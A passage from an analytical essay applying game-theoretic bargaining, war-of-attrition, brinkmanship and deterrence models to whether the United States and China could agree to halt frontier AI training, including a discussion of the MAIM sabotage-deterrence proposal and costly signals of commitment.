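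Secrets about strength make agreement harder. Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Equals have even chances in a race, and a strong state beats a weak one 80% of the time, so a strong state expects to win 65% of the time. If both states happen to be strong, their expected chances of winning add up to 130%. A procedure that always produces agreement must satisfy both, and it can't offer more to a state that claims to be strong, because a weak state would make the same claim. It therefore works only if a breakdown would do the two states combined harm of at least 0.3, where winning the race is worth 1. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that below some threshold of combined harm, no procedure can guarantee agreement. Above the threshold at least one procedure can, and a third party could make up a shortfall by paying the two sides to settle.

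They note that a combined cost as large as the entire stake would always be enough, but think real conflicts rarely reach that level. A race to ASI might reach it. In the version of the race model in which a halted state really stops, an even race leaves each state worse off than a joint halt by 0.075 + 0.15*C*, where *C* is its cost of losing control. The two states' combined loss exceeds the entire stake, which is 1, when both have a *C* above about 2.8. But the theorem treats costs as known, so each government would have to know that the other was this worried.

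Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a halt easier to sustain, which seems to contradict Fey and Ramsay. Both could be right. If neither government knows who is ahead, neither has a secret to exploit, and each may hesitate to start a race it could lose. Bargaining problems arise when each knows its own strength but not its rival's. Governments that know what their own laboratories have built are probably closer to this second case.

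### How sure must a state be that its rival will stop?

So far, we have assumed that both states halt once B accepts. In practice, each would still have to decide whether to stop, without being certain that the other would. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), treats trust as a belief about the other side's preferences. A state is trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

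Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about *C* to future work, but their payoffs are enough to calculate how confident a state must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. Take two equal states again, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, and suppose one has a *C* of 2. If its rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.500 to it and racing 0.450, so it gains 0.050 by pausing. If its rival races, pausing is worth −0.063 and racing 0.125, so it loses 0.188 by pausing. It should therefore pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause (0.188/(0.188 + 0.050)).

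With a *C* of 4, the gain from pausing alongside the rival rises to 0.296 and the loss from pausing alone falls to 0.133. The state then needs to be only 31% sure that the rival will pause too. A government that is very worried about losing control can therefore have good reason to pause even if it mostly distrusts its rival.

These figures understate how sure a government must be of its rival before it halts frontier training, because a paused state in the original model can still win. If a halted state can't win, a government with a *C* of 4 needs to be 63% sure of its rival, and one with a *C* of 2 won't halt however sure it is.

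Each government's decision also depends on what it believes about the other's *C*. In an example with the original payoffs, each government has a *C* of 1, 2 or 4, and its rival considers the three values equally likely. A government with a *C* of 1 always races. One with a *C* of 2 needs to be 79% sure that its rival will pause, but even if every rival with a *C* of 2 or 4 paused, the chance would be only 67%, so it races too. A government with a *C* of 4 therefore has a 33% chance of facing a rival that might also pause, which is just enough for it to pause.

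In four cases out of nine, both governments have a *C* of at least 2 and would prefer a joint pause to any other outcome, but at most one case in nine ends in a joint pause. Two governments with a *C* of 2 race only because each suspects the other might be less worried. If each thought the chance that its rival had a *C* of 4 was 30% instead of 33%, with the rest split evenly between 1 and 2, no government would pause.

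Mistaken beliefs about a rival's fear can wreck a halt just as surely as mistaken beliefs about its resolve, though they tend to do so differently. A government that overestimates its rival's fear demands too much, while one that underestimates that fear won't risk stopping.

### Looking ready to race and reluctant to race

While negotiating terms, B therefore wants A to think that it hardly fears a race, but when the time comes to stop, it wants A to think that it fears one a great deal.

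In the race model, both impressions concern the same number, B's *C*. Suppose the states are equal and a halted state can't win. If A knew that B's *C* was 1, A could push B down to about 0.28 of the stake before B preferred to race. If A knew it was 4, A could leave B with almost nothing. But a B with a *C* of 1 would also break an even halt as soon as A stopped, so A has the least reason to sign with the B that is in the best position to demand good terms.

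A also cannot rely on B's claims to be worried. Even a B that means to cheat gains if A stops, so it will say it fears a loss of control. Xi's insistence on human control of AI is consistent with a government that is ready to halt or one that hopes only the Americans will. Trump's refusal to slow down is just as ambiguous, since a president who might stop on good enough terms could say the same thing.

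A state can send both messages at once if it threatens only to match what its rival does. "We will race if you race" and "we will stop if you stop" are both true of any state in a trust game. When a halted state can't win, the threat needs little proof, because racing is the best reply to a racing rival for any value of *C*. A government that wants a halt can therefore put most of its effort into assuring its rival that it will stop too, without much fear of looking weak.

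B will find it harder to assure A that it won't cheat if it also threatens, "We will race unless you give us better terms." If B's *C* is 4, an even race is worth about −0.18 to it, so it would do better with even a tiny share of the stake in a joint halt. A therefore has good reason to doubt the threat. If A does believe it, A will conclude that B's *C* is low and start to worry about cheating.

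How much hard bargaining by B damages A's trust depends on how an ambitious B would respond to the same terms. Suppose A, with a *C* of 4 and the original payoffs, thinks that B is equally likely to have a *C* of 1 or 4. A 50% chance that B has a *C* of 4 is enough for A to pause. Suppose also that inspections would make cheating difficult, so a B with a *C* of 1 always rejects A's opening terms, while a B with a *C* of 4 rejects them one time in four, hoping for better ones. After a rejection, the chance that B has a *C* of 4 falls to 0.125/0.625, or 20%, which is too low for A to pause even if B later signs.

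But if cheating were easy, an ambitious B would sign almost anything, because it wouldn't expect to comply. A B that argued over every clause would then look more sincere than one that signed at once, so it would be a mistake to treat every tough negotiator as a likely cheat.

The two sides could also try to settle the terms early with a formula that doesn't depend on resolve, such as letting each keep the computing power it had on a certain date. Neither would then gain much by looking fearless, and each could concentrate on showing that it would stop training. This is close to the arbitrator's solution and has the same drawbacks: a government that expects to win more by threatening will resist the formula, and the two sides have to agree on how strong each of them is.

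Another option is to send different messages to different audiences. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, tried something like this in July 1914. According to Fearon, he hid the strength of Germany's support for Austria to avoid making Germany look like the aggressor to the British or the Social Democrats at home. He pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

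American officials would face the reverse problem if they privately wanted a joint halt. They have told voters that the United States won't pause, and Beijing has heard them. A private assurance would have to convince Chinese officials despite those statements, and they would know that Trump could deny having given it.

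## Who gives way in a standoff, and when?

Two governments could each promise to halt training and still deadlock over who goes first. Suppose each announces, "We will halt once you have." This offer is easy to make because it commits a government to nothing until its rival halts. Whichever halts second gets a little more progress, so each waits for the other, and both keep running the risks of a race.

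### The war of attrition

Game theorists call a standoff like this a war of attrition. Holding out harms both sides, and the first to quit loses the prize. The earliest models came from evolutionary biology, and economists later used them to study lobbying and struggling industries (Levin, 2004, *Wars of Attrition*).

Here quitting means halting first, and the prize, *v*, is what a state gains by halting second. Each unit of time spent holding out lowers a state's payoff by 1. Only the ratio of the prize to this loss matters, so a state with high resolve, meaning a high *v*, may either want the extra progress badly or have little fear of the race.

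Each state knows its own *v* but not its rival's. Let *F*(*v*) be the chance that a rival's prize is worth less than *v*, and *f*(*v*) the density of rivals at exactly that value. Suppose a state with value *v* plans to quit at time *t*(*v*), and more resolved states plan to quit later. If a state that is about to quit waits a moment longer, *dt*, it pays *dt*. It wins *v* if its rival quits in that moment, and the chance of that is [*f*(*v*)/(1 − *F*(*v*))] × *dt*/*t*′(*v*). The state has picked the right time to quit if the cost of waiting equals the expected gain, which gives

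*t*′(*v*) = *v* · *f*(*v*)/(1 − *F*(*v*)).

*An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction* (Krishna and Morgan, 1994) proved that a rule of this kind is an equilibrium even when each side's information bears on what the prize is worth to the other, as long as the two sides' information isn't too closely related. With AI, each government's information probably does bear on what the prize is worth to the other, because both are guessing how decisive a lead would be.

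If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the formula becomes *t*(*v*) = −*v* − ln(1 − *v*).

| Value of the prize | When the state quits | Average value for a rival still holding out | Chance that both are still in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 0.95 | 1% |

Less resolved states concede early, so those still holding out late in a standoff are more resolved than average. State A can't learn State B's resolve by asking, but it can infer it from how long B holds out, because a less resolved B won't endure a long standoff. Concessions also become rarer over time, since the states most willing to concede have already done so.

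A state with a *v* of 0.9 will hold out until it has spent 1.40, which is more than the prize is worth to it. It expects to spend only about 0.41 on average, because most rivals quit early. But if it meets a stubborn rival, it can't recover the money it has already spent, so at each point it only has to decide whether holding out a moment longer is worth the extra cost. Krishna and Morgan show that the holding-out time grows without limit as *v* approaches its maximum, even though the prize is finite.

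Together, the two sides lose an average of one third by holding out, which is half of the prize's average value to the winner. They would do better to toss a coin, because a state with value *v* expects *v*/2 from a coin toss and only *v*²/2 from the contest. Even the most resolved state therefore has no reason to prefer the contest. But the loser of the toss would have to halt first, and a promise to do that is no more credible than any other promise to halt.

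### Why the tougher state can lose

So far the two states have looked identical from the outside, and each has expected the other to follow the same rule. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, found that with private information there is generally a range of other equilibria in which the two sides follow different rules. If everyone expects A to hold out indefinitely, B does best to halt at once, even if B has more to gain than A.

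Even when there are no secrets, the side with less to gain can be more likely to win. In Levin's example, both sides know that the prize is worth 5 to one of them and 10 to the other. In one equilibrium, both quit at random, and the side that values the prize at 5 wins two times in three. Each side quits just often enough to keep its rival indifferent between quitting and staying. The side with more to gain will stay for a smaller chance that its rival quits, so its rival quits less often.

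The oddity disappears if there is a small chance that either side will never quit, no matter how much it loses by holding out. Suppose each state has a 1% chance of being like this, and the prize is worth twice as much to A as to B. B then quits at the very start 90% of the time, according to Levin's formula. B could pretend to be the kind of state that never quits, but A loses less by keeping up the same pretence, relative to what it stands to win.

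A reputation for being unable to stop can help a state in a standoff. A president who says he can't restrain his country's AI companies may persuade the other side to halt training first. But the other side will do so only if it believes he will follow, so his claim also gives it a reason not to halt.

### Fearon's point of no return

In the basic war of attrition, a state can leave at any time and lose only what it has already spent. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) instead studied crises in which a leader can attack, back down or escalate at each moment. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, the political damage from retreating in public, and these rise as the confrontation goes on.

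In the model in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014), each state knows its own cost of war but not its rival's. At some point in the crisis, the audience costs of backing down equal the cost of war for the most war-averse state that has not yet backed down. After that, every remaining state would rather fight than back down.

The point after which a side will never back down comes at the same time for both sides. If A knew that B would never back down after week 10, A would gain nothing by waiting until week 12 to give in, and would face higher audience costs. Any A that was ever going to give in would therefore do so by week 10.

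Suppose the prize is worth 1 to each side, each side's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and audience costs rise by 0.1 a week. The point of no return is then week 10. A third of states have backed down by week 5 and half by week 10. The other half, whose costs of war are below 1, never back down. In a quarter of crises, neither side backs down and they go to war. If audience costs rise twice as fast for both sides, the point of no return comes at week 5, but the chance of war is still a quarter.

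Fearon concluded that the visible balance of power has no direct effect once a crisis has begun. Both sides could see that balance beforehand, and a state that looks weak but enters anyway probably has some hidden reason for confidence. This selection effect also matters in his other paper on crisis signalling, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*. Once a crisis is under way, the outcome depends on whose audience costs rise faster. In his model, the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is always less likely to back down.

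Özyurt found an exception to Fearon's prediction that the democracy will hold out longer. He assumes that a state might never back down for reasons unrelated to the cost of war, for instance because its leader is certain that nobody at home would accept a retreat. If this is likely enough, the state whose audience costs rise faster is at a disadvantage. Its rival has to back down at a higher rate to make it worthwhile for that state to wait, so if the rival holds out, it soon looks immovable. If the two states are otherwise identical, the disadvantage appears when the chance that a state is immovable, divided by the chance that it isn't, exceeds the value of the prize divided by the cost of war. If war costs 20 times as much as the prize is worth, a 5% chance is enough. A failed negotiation over AI might end in catastrophe, so Fearon's prediction is unreliable here.

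A dispute over who halts first could well have a point of no return. The closest equivalent to attacking would be giving up on a deal and racing to the finish, or sabotaging the rival's data centres. Each time American officials say that the United States can't pause, they make it more embarrassing for a later president to halt first. Voters would punish that president at once, while the dangers of racing are uncertain and might fall on a successor. So the point of no return could come long before a government concerned only with the dangers would want it to.

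Researchers disagree about how heavily voters punish leaders for backing down, but *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) estimates that the penalty can be large enough to make a president prefer a war he won't win.

### Brinkmanship

Nuclear war would be so destructive that hardly anyone believes a threat to start one on purpose. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a state can still threaten to raise the risk of a war that neither side wants. Troops on alert may misread an order, or a clash at sea may escalate. Both sides let this risk grow until one can no longer tolerate it and gives way. Robert Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990) analyses such contests when neither state is sure of the other's resolve.

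The cautious B from earlier would accept a 5% risk of disaster, and the determined B a 25% risk. If each month of the standoff carries a 2% chance of disaster, the cautious B would wait at most two and a half months for A to give way, and the determined B about 14 months, even if each were sure that A eventually would.

The mathematics is the same as in the war of attrition. The expected harm from holding out for a month is the chance of disaster that month multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing the largest possible prize, and the values are spread evenly as before. The overall chance that the standoff ends in disaster is then about 1.6%. If each month becomes twice as dangerous, the overall chance stays at 1.6%, because both sides give up in half the time. This is the "neutrality of escalation" in the subtitle of Barry Nalebuff's 1986 article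 on brinkmanship. But if the disaster itself becomes twice as bad, the overall chance falls to about 0.8%, because fear of the worse outcome makes both sides give up sooner.

A race to train frontier AI resembles brinkmanship in that loss of control would hurt both sides, and neither can be sure of preventing it. A government could therefore keep training partly to frighten its rival into halting first. But the danger may jump suddenly when a model crosses some unknown level of capability. Leaders might then go from very little risk to a great deal without noticing, and so not become frightened enough to halt in time.

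### What continued training changes

In all these contests, holding out is painful and helps a state win only by wearing down its rival. In an AI race, holding out means continuing to train, which earns a state money, makes it more capable, and may win it the race outright. A government that keeps training may therefore be showing great resolve or just benefiting from the race, and its rival can't easily tell which.

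Suppose a joint halt is worth 0 to each state, outright victory 1, defeat −1 and disaster −4. Each month of racing carries a 1% chance of disaster. If the two states are evenly matched and each has a 3% chance of winning outright in any month, the expected gain from victory cancels the expected loss from defeat. The race is then an ordinary war of attrition in which each state loses an average of 0.04 a month from the risk of disaster.

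Suppose the leader has a 5% monthly chance of winning and the follower has 1%. On average, the leader loses nothing by waiting, while the follower loses 0.08 a month. A simple attrition model would predict that the follower will halt first.

But if the follower halts, the leader will break its promise to halt as well. With its rival stopped, the leader still has a 5% chance of victory each month against a 1% chance of disaster, and it gains 0.01 a month by continuing to train. The follower expects this, so it won't halt. In an ordinary war of attrition, the winner just collects the prize, but here the winner has to stop training just after its rival's halt has made training more attractive. Each of the two evenly matched states would keep its promise, because it would lose 0.01 a month by training alone.

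The two governments may also have too little time to learn much about each other during a standoff. In both examples, there is a 7% chance each month that somebody wins or disaster strikes, so the race is more likely than not to be over within ten months. With more than two contestants, the contest may continue after one state gives way.

### Racing to move first

As the finish gets closer, each side may worry less about halting first and more about finishing second. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* analyses this last stage, when two states are deciding whether to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I* and has a probability π of being safe. A safe AGI is worth *V*, of which the state that deploys first gets a share 1 − *S* and the other gets *S*. An unsafe one costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are

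First to deploy: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The disaster term, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares being first with being second. The state prefers to be first once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], a threshold that does not depend on how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose *I* is 10, π is 0.5, *D* is 100 and the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0. A state prefers being first to being second once AGI is worth more than 20, but deploying it has a positive expected value only above 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the suicide region, where a state deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more by coming second. If AGI is worth 60, the first state to deploy expects −30 and the other expects −50. Raising *D* to 400 leaves the lower threshold at 20 and moves the upper one to 420, so a worse disaster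 makes the suicide region larger.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that doesn't launch a first strike stays safe as long as its rival doesn't launch one either, so waiting is worth about 0. With the same numbers, and with π now the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, a state attacks only if victory is worth more than 120. If *D* rises to 400, the threshold rises to 420. Fear of disaster therefore deters a nuclear attack but not the deployment of AGI.

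The two cases differ mainly because Tan assumes that if the state waits, a rival in a nuclear standoff will also wait, but a rival in an AI race will deploy. He argues that once a race is under way, the opponent's acceleration is the default. But if AGI is worth 60 and neither state deploys it, both get 0, which is better than the −30 from deploying alone, so the two states are in a trust game. The same is true throughout the suicide region, because deploying alone is worse than waiting together whenever *V* is below the upper threshold.

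Still, Tan has a stronger reason for pessimism, which is that AGI is likely to become more valuable over time. Suppose both states know that by next December AGI will be worth deploying even if the other holds back. Each would then want to deploy first, in November, and if both expect that, each would rather deploy in October. Repeating this reasoning can move the date back to the present, so that the agreement fails immediately. To last in this model, a halt would have to prevent both states from deploying once it becomes worthwhile, or make coming second much less harmful.

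One of Tan's proposals is for the states to share the prize. With the numbers above, the second state would need to get about 45% of it to stop competition from pushing deployment earlier than is best for the two states together. He also thinks reliable monitoring could calm the race while both sides are far from AGI. But it might set off a sprint near the end, when the state that is behind learns it is about to lose.

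If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, as Fearon expects, the losing state can still retaliate. The first state to deploy would then face a danger of its own that doesn't cancel out. Tan also assumes that the two states are identical and that both know π, *D* and *V*, so his formal results don't account for hidden resolve.

Tan relaxes one of these assumptions by letting each state think itself more careful than its rival. In this version, the more a government fears a catastrophe, the sooner it deploys. For example, if A thinks its own AGI would be safe half the time and B's only 40% of the time, then with *D* at 100 the threshold for deployment falls from 20 to zero. A would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it, just to keep B from deploying a more dangerous one.

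Attrition and preemption therefore lead to opposite predictions about the effects of a serious but survivable AI accident. In a war of attrition, governments that came to see the danger as greater would have more to lose by holding out, and one of them would probably halt sooner. Tan expects such an accident to do little to slow the race, and to speed it up if each side blames the other's carelessness. His prediction is more plausible when both governments think that AGI is months away. If they think it is many years away, neither has much to fear from being behind next month, and the accident is more likely to make one of them stop.

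## Can a rival be coerced into halting?

A government that sees a rival nearing a decisive AI system, and can't risk waiting for it to halt first, has three options. It can let the rival finish. It can seek an agreement on what the rival builds and how it uses the system. Or it can try to coerce the rival with sanctions, sabotage or the threat of force.

Coercion can also back up an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, allows limited military action as a last resort against a state building superintelligence. Its drafters stress that any use of force should stop once the danger has clearly gone.

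### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument for coercion. They reason that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one could destroy them. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they will sabotage the project before it is complete. If every government expects this, none will bid for dominance. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate.

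Sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference and escalate through open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes will probably be unnecessary, because quieter methods can disrupt a large AI project fairly easily. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because they expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force.

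MAIM is a prediction that the threat of sabotage will keep any state from building superintelligence alone. It is also a recommendation that governments keep their AI projects open to sabotage and make the standoff safer. They would spell out how they might escalate, build large data centres far from cities, allow inspections and agree not to fortify their facilities. The precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation, for instance because sabotage might start a nuclear war.

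Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, with China as the state making the threats. He gives about a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China attacks American AI development, and if it does, a 60% chance that America backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

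The figures are one researcher's judgement. Delaney counts the second step as met only if attacks delay American development by at least six months, so a threat that worked without an attack wouldn't count, even though that is the result Hendrycks and colleagues want.

### Stopping a project that has already begun

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep a rival from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make the rival do something, such as stop what it is already doing. Scholars generally consider compellence harder to achieve.

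Suppose state A is considering an AI project that will cost 8 and be worth 20 if A completes it. State B threatens to sabotage it just before the end. If the chance of successful sabotage is *r*, A's expected gain is 20(1 − *r*) − 8, so A will start unless *r* is above 60%. Once A has spent 6 of the 8, which it can't recover, it has only 2 left to pay and will continue unless *r* is above 90%.

The chance of successful sabotage depends on B's capability and resolve. If B's sabotage would work 80% of the time, A won't start when it thinks B is at least 75% likely to carry out the threat. Halfway through the project, when A has 4 left to spend, it is only just willing to stop even if it is certain B will try. When A has only 2 left to spend, the threat can't stop it.

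Compellence has other disadvantages. A state that abandons a project under pressure backs down in public, while one that never starts can claim it never wanted to. The state making the demand also has to set a deadline and act if the target misses it, whereas a deterring state can wait. And the target may worry that giving in will bring further demands.

Companies in the United States and China are already training advanced models, so demanding a halt today would mostly be compellence. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want to prevent what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. Threats to prevent this might still count as deterrence, but only if they come before the recursion begins.

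RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. In the example, stopping early saves A only the money it hasn't yet spent, which is very little near the end.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, and it might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it fortified its projects and refused to negotiate, other states would learn that it was hostile. These points are reasonable, but they mostly show that sabotage could slow a rival or expose its intentions, not that it would persuade the rival to halt.

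### What happens to a state that gives in

B also has to pair its threat with an assurance, since A might fear that B will use a halt to build its own superintelligence. The table shows how likely successful sabotage has to be before A halts, assuming A would lose 15 if B took advantage. A would suffer that loss whether it halted or B destroyed its project.

| What A expects from B once A's project is gone | Before A starts | After A has spent 6 of the 8 |
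|---|---|---|
| B leaves A alone | 60% | 90% |
| B takes advantage | 77% | 94% |

If B's sabotage works 80% of the time, then without the assurance A must be 96% confident in B's resolve before it will decide not to start, up from 75% with it.

MAIM does offer some assurance, because both sides are vulnerable. If A halts but can still sabotage B's projects, B can't easily exploit the halt. This gives both sides a reason to leave their data centres exposed, but the arrangement disadvantages a state that is worse at sabotage than its rival. Delaney adds that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects.

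*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States, as the leading state, reassure its adversaries by deciding not to threaten their existence, even if it gains AI powerful enough to do so. If China believed this, it would have less reason to attack. Delaney doubts that the United States could bind itself this way, because ordinary international pressure would have little effect on a state that already had a decisive advantage. He suggests that it could instruct its AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build an AI system that would, though he thinks it may be unwilling to restrict itself that much.

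### Where to draw the red line

A threat to punish some action works only if both sides can tell when it has happened. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line that triggers punishment. A rival must be unable to reach the dangerous capability without crossing the line, the threatening state must be able to monitor whether the rival has crossed it, and both must understand where it is.

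Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A state could advance in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that training a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research, and that even its developers can't predict by how much. It is already somewhat unclear where an intelligence recursion begins. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI coding agents are now so important in AI engineering that the early stages of such a feedback loop have arguably begun.

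Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by bringing down the power grid. Governments could also clarify their limits through continuing talks, and if those failed, a rival would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

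The comparison is only partly convincing. A cyberattack that blacks out a country is obvious once it happens, however vague the warning was. But people outside a laboratory might not notice when its AI systems went from doing most of the research to doing nearly all of it. So the example supports being vague about how a state will respond more than about what it will respond to.

### Seeing it in time

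Wildeford and Delaney worry that a state could hide its data centres or spread training across many sites, and that outsiders might struggle to assess even a visible project. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will make states accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs to see what its rival is doing before it can threaten punishment, but under MAIM it can see this only by making threats. To avoid this problem, the state would have to make a threat unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks a lot like blackmail.

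Hendrycks and Khoja answer that secrecy will be difficult. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that give off a lot of heat, and most laboratories have lax security. Spy agencies would watch these projects with or without MAIM. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, so it isn't an objection to MAIM in particular.

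A standing threat to attack adds another way for mistakes to cause harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training a record-breaking system in a particular data centre, and considers firing missiles at the site to keep its threat credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects both sides to watch each other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja propose reducing this danger with inspections and agreed steps of escalation, which again require the rivals to cooperate.

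Another concern, which MIRI cites, is that the last stage, from automated research to superintelligence, could be too quick for a rival to identify and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have this stage taking months to years. If it proved faster, they would use inspections to enforce earlier limits that left more time. MIRI itself proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of enough of them to train a frontier model.

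The two sides are fairly close here. The earlier line would amount to a halt on frontier training enforced by threats, but those threats would be harder to believe. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to keep a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think either might take the risk if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself explosively. A threat tied to the last stage is therefore easier to believe but may leave too little time. A threat to bomb a half-built data centre would leave plenty of time, but its owner might think it a bluff.

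### Whether sabotage would work

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project but doubts it could end one. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model, and an attack on their hardware would probably leave much of it intact. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either, though MIRI concedes that the sample is limited. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

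Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects are vulnerable now and would be expensive to protect, and that powerful states could cut off the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better chips and algorithms will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so they think deterrence could slow progress for a while but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues never meant the standoff to last for decades.

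If sabotage only delays a project, B could threaten to harm A in other ways. MIRI sees this as a move from denial, in which B makes the project fail, to punishment, in which B makes A suffer for attempting it. Punishment can outweigh a larger prize, but it is more likely than denial to lead to war.

Some analysts would rather make sabotage pointless. Mazarr proposes that America and China each promise not to attack the other's AI development, and that America disperse and harden its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also want to make the American AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict without disrupting its progress. These measures might well prevent a war, but they would remove both the threat that was supposed to make states halt and the mutual vulnerability that was supposed to reassure a state that had halted.

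### Risking war to stop a rival

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection to MAIM's credibility is that a state can deter sabotage too. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war. There is a precedent for holding back from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but didn't.

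China might also not care enough to attack. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders could be content to let America develop AGI first, steal what they can and try to make better use of it. Sabotage would then be counterproductive. If Chinese leaders also share Fearon's view that AGI won't overcome nuclear deterrence, they have less to fear from coming second.

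Hendrycks and Khoja note that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. Sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it, so they think critics are wrong to demand the clear attribution that nuclear deterrence needs. This argument holds for disabling a project, but coercion is harder to do anonymously, because A has to know what B wants and believe that B will stop the sabotage if A complies.

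### If both sides could see everything

Even if inspectors could tell each government exactly what the other was training and how close it was to superintelligence, A still wouldn't know whether B was willing to risk a war. Such inspections would solve the problems of hidden projects and mistaken strikes. The governments could also agree on a red line more easily and would have more time to react when someone crossed it, though sabotage might still fail for technical reasons.

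Suppose sabotage carries a 10% risk of war. The determined B from earlier, which accepts a risk of up to 25%, will attempt it, but the cautious B, which accepts only up to 5%, won't. A hasn't started its project and thinks the two types are equally likely. If sabotage works 80% of the time, A faces a 40% chance of losing the project. That is below the 60% needed to deter it, so A starts. There is a 50% chance that B is determined and attacks, so the overall chance of war is 5%.

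If A had known B's resolve, there would have been no sabotage and no risk of war, because A wouldn't have started the project against a determined B and a cautious B wouldn't have attacked. Fear of war might also have held A back, but in this example only if A expected to lose more than 80 in a war, which is four times what the project is worth. B can't observe that fear either, so it may expect A to give in when A won't.

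Hendrycks and Khoja, like Delaney, suggest that B could show how serious it is by escalating gradually. But covert sabotage with a 2% risk of war wouldn't help much, because the cautious B would do that too. To show that it was determined, B would have to take a step with more than a 5% risk of war, which is the kind of step that worries the critics of MAIM.

Perfect monitoring would also leave part of the assurance problem unsolved. A could see that B had stopped its own training, but would still have to guess what B would demand next.

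## Which signals would make a promise to halt believable?

A government planning a secret training run can make the same promise to halt as one that intends to keep it. To be believed, an honest government must either send a costly signal, an act that would be too damaging for a cheat to copy, or arrange to lose so much by breaking its promise that its rival needn't worry about its intentions.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

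In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon described two costly signals. Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty, such as public disgrace, that they will face only if they break their word. They sink costs by spending something up front that they can't get back, for example by mobilising troops. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that the two signals differ in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on what the state does next. Combining these two features in the other two ways gives two more signals, which he called instalment costs and reducible costs.

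| Signal | When the state pays | Cost if it keeps its promise | Cost if it breaks its promise | Possible form in a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | None | Full | A public law against frontier training |
| Sunk costs | Now | Full | Full | Scrapping a computing cluster |
| Instalment costs | Later | Full | Full | Years of upkeep for inspectors |
| Reducible costs | Now | Refunded | Full | Chips or money in escrow, held by a third party |

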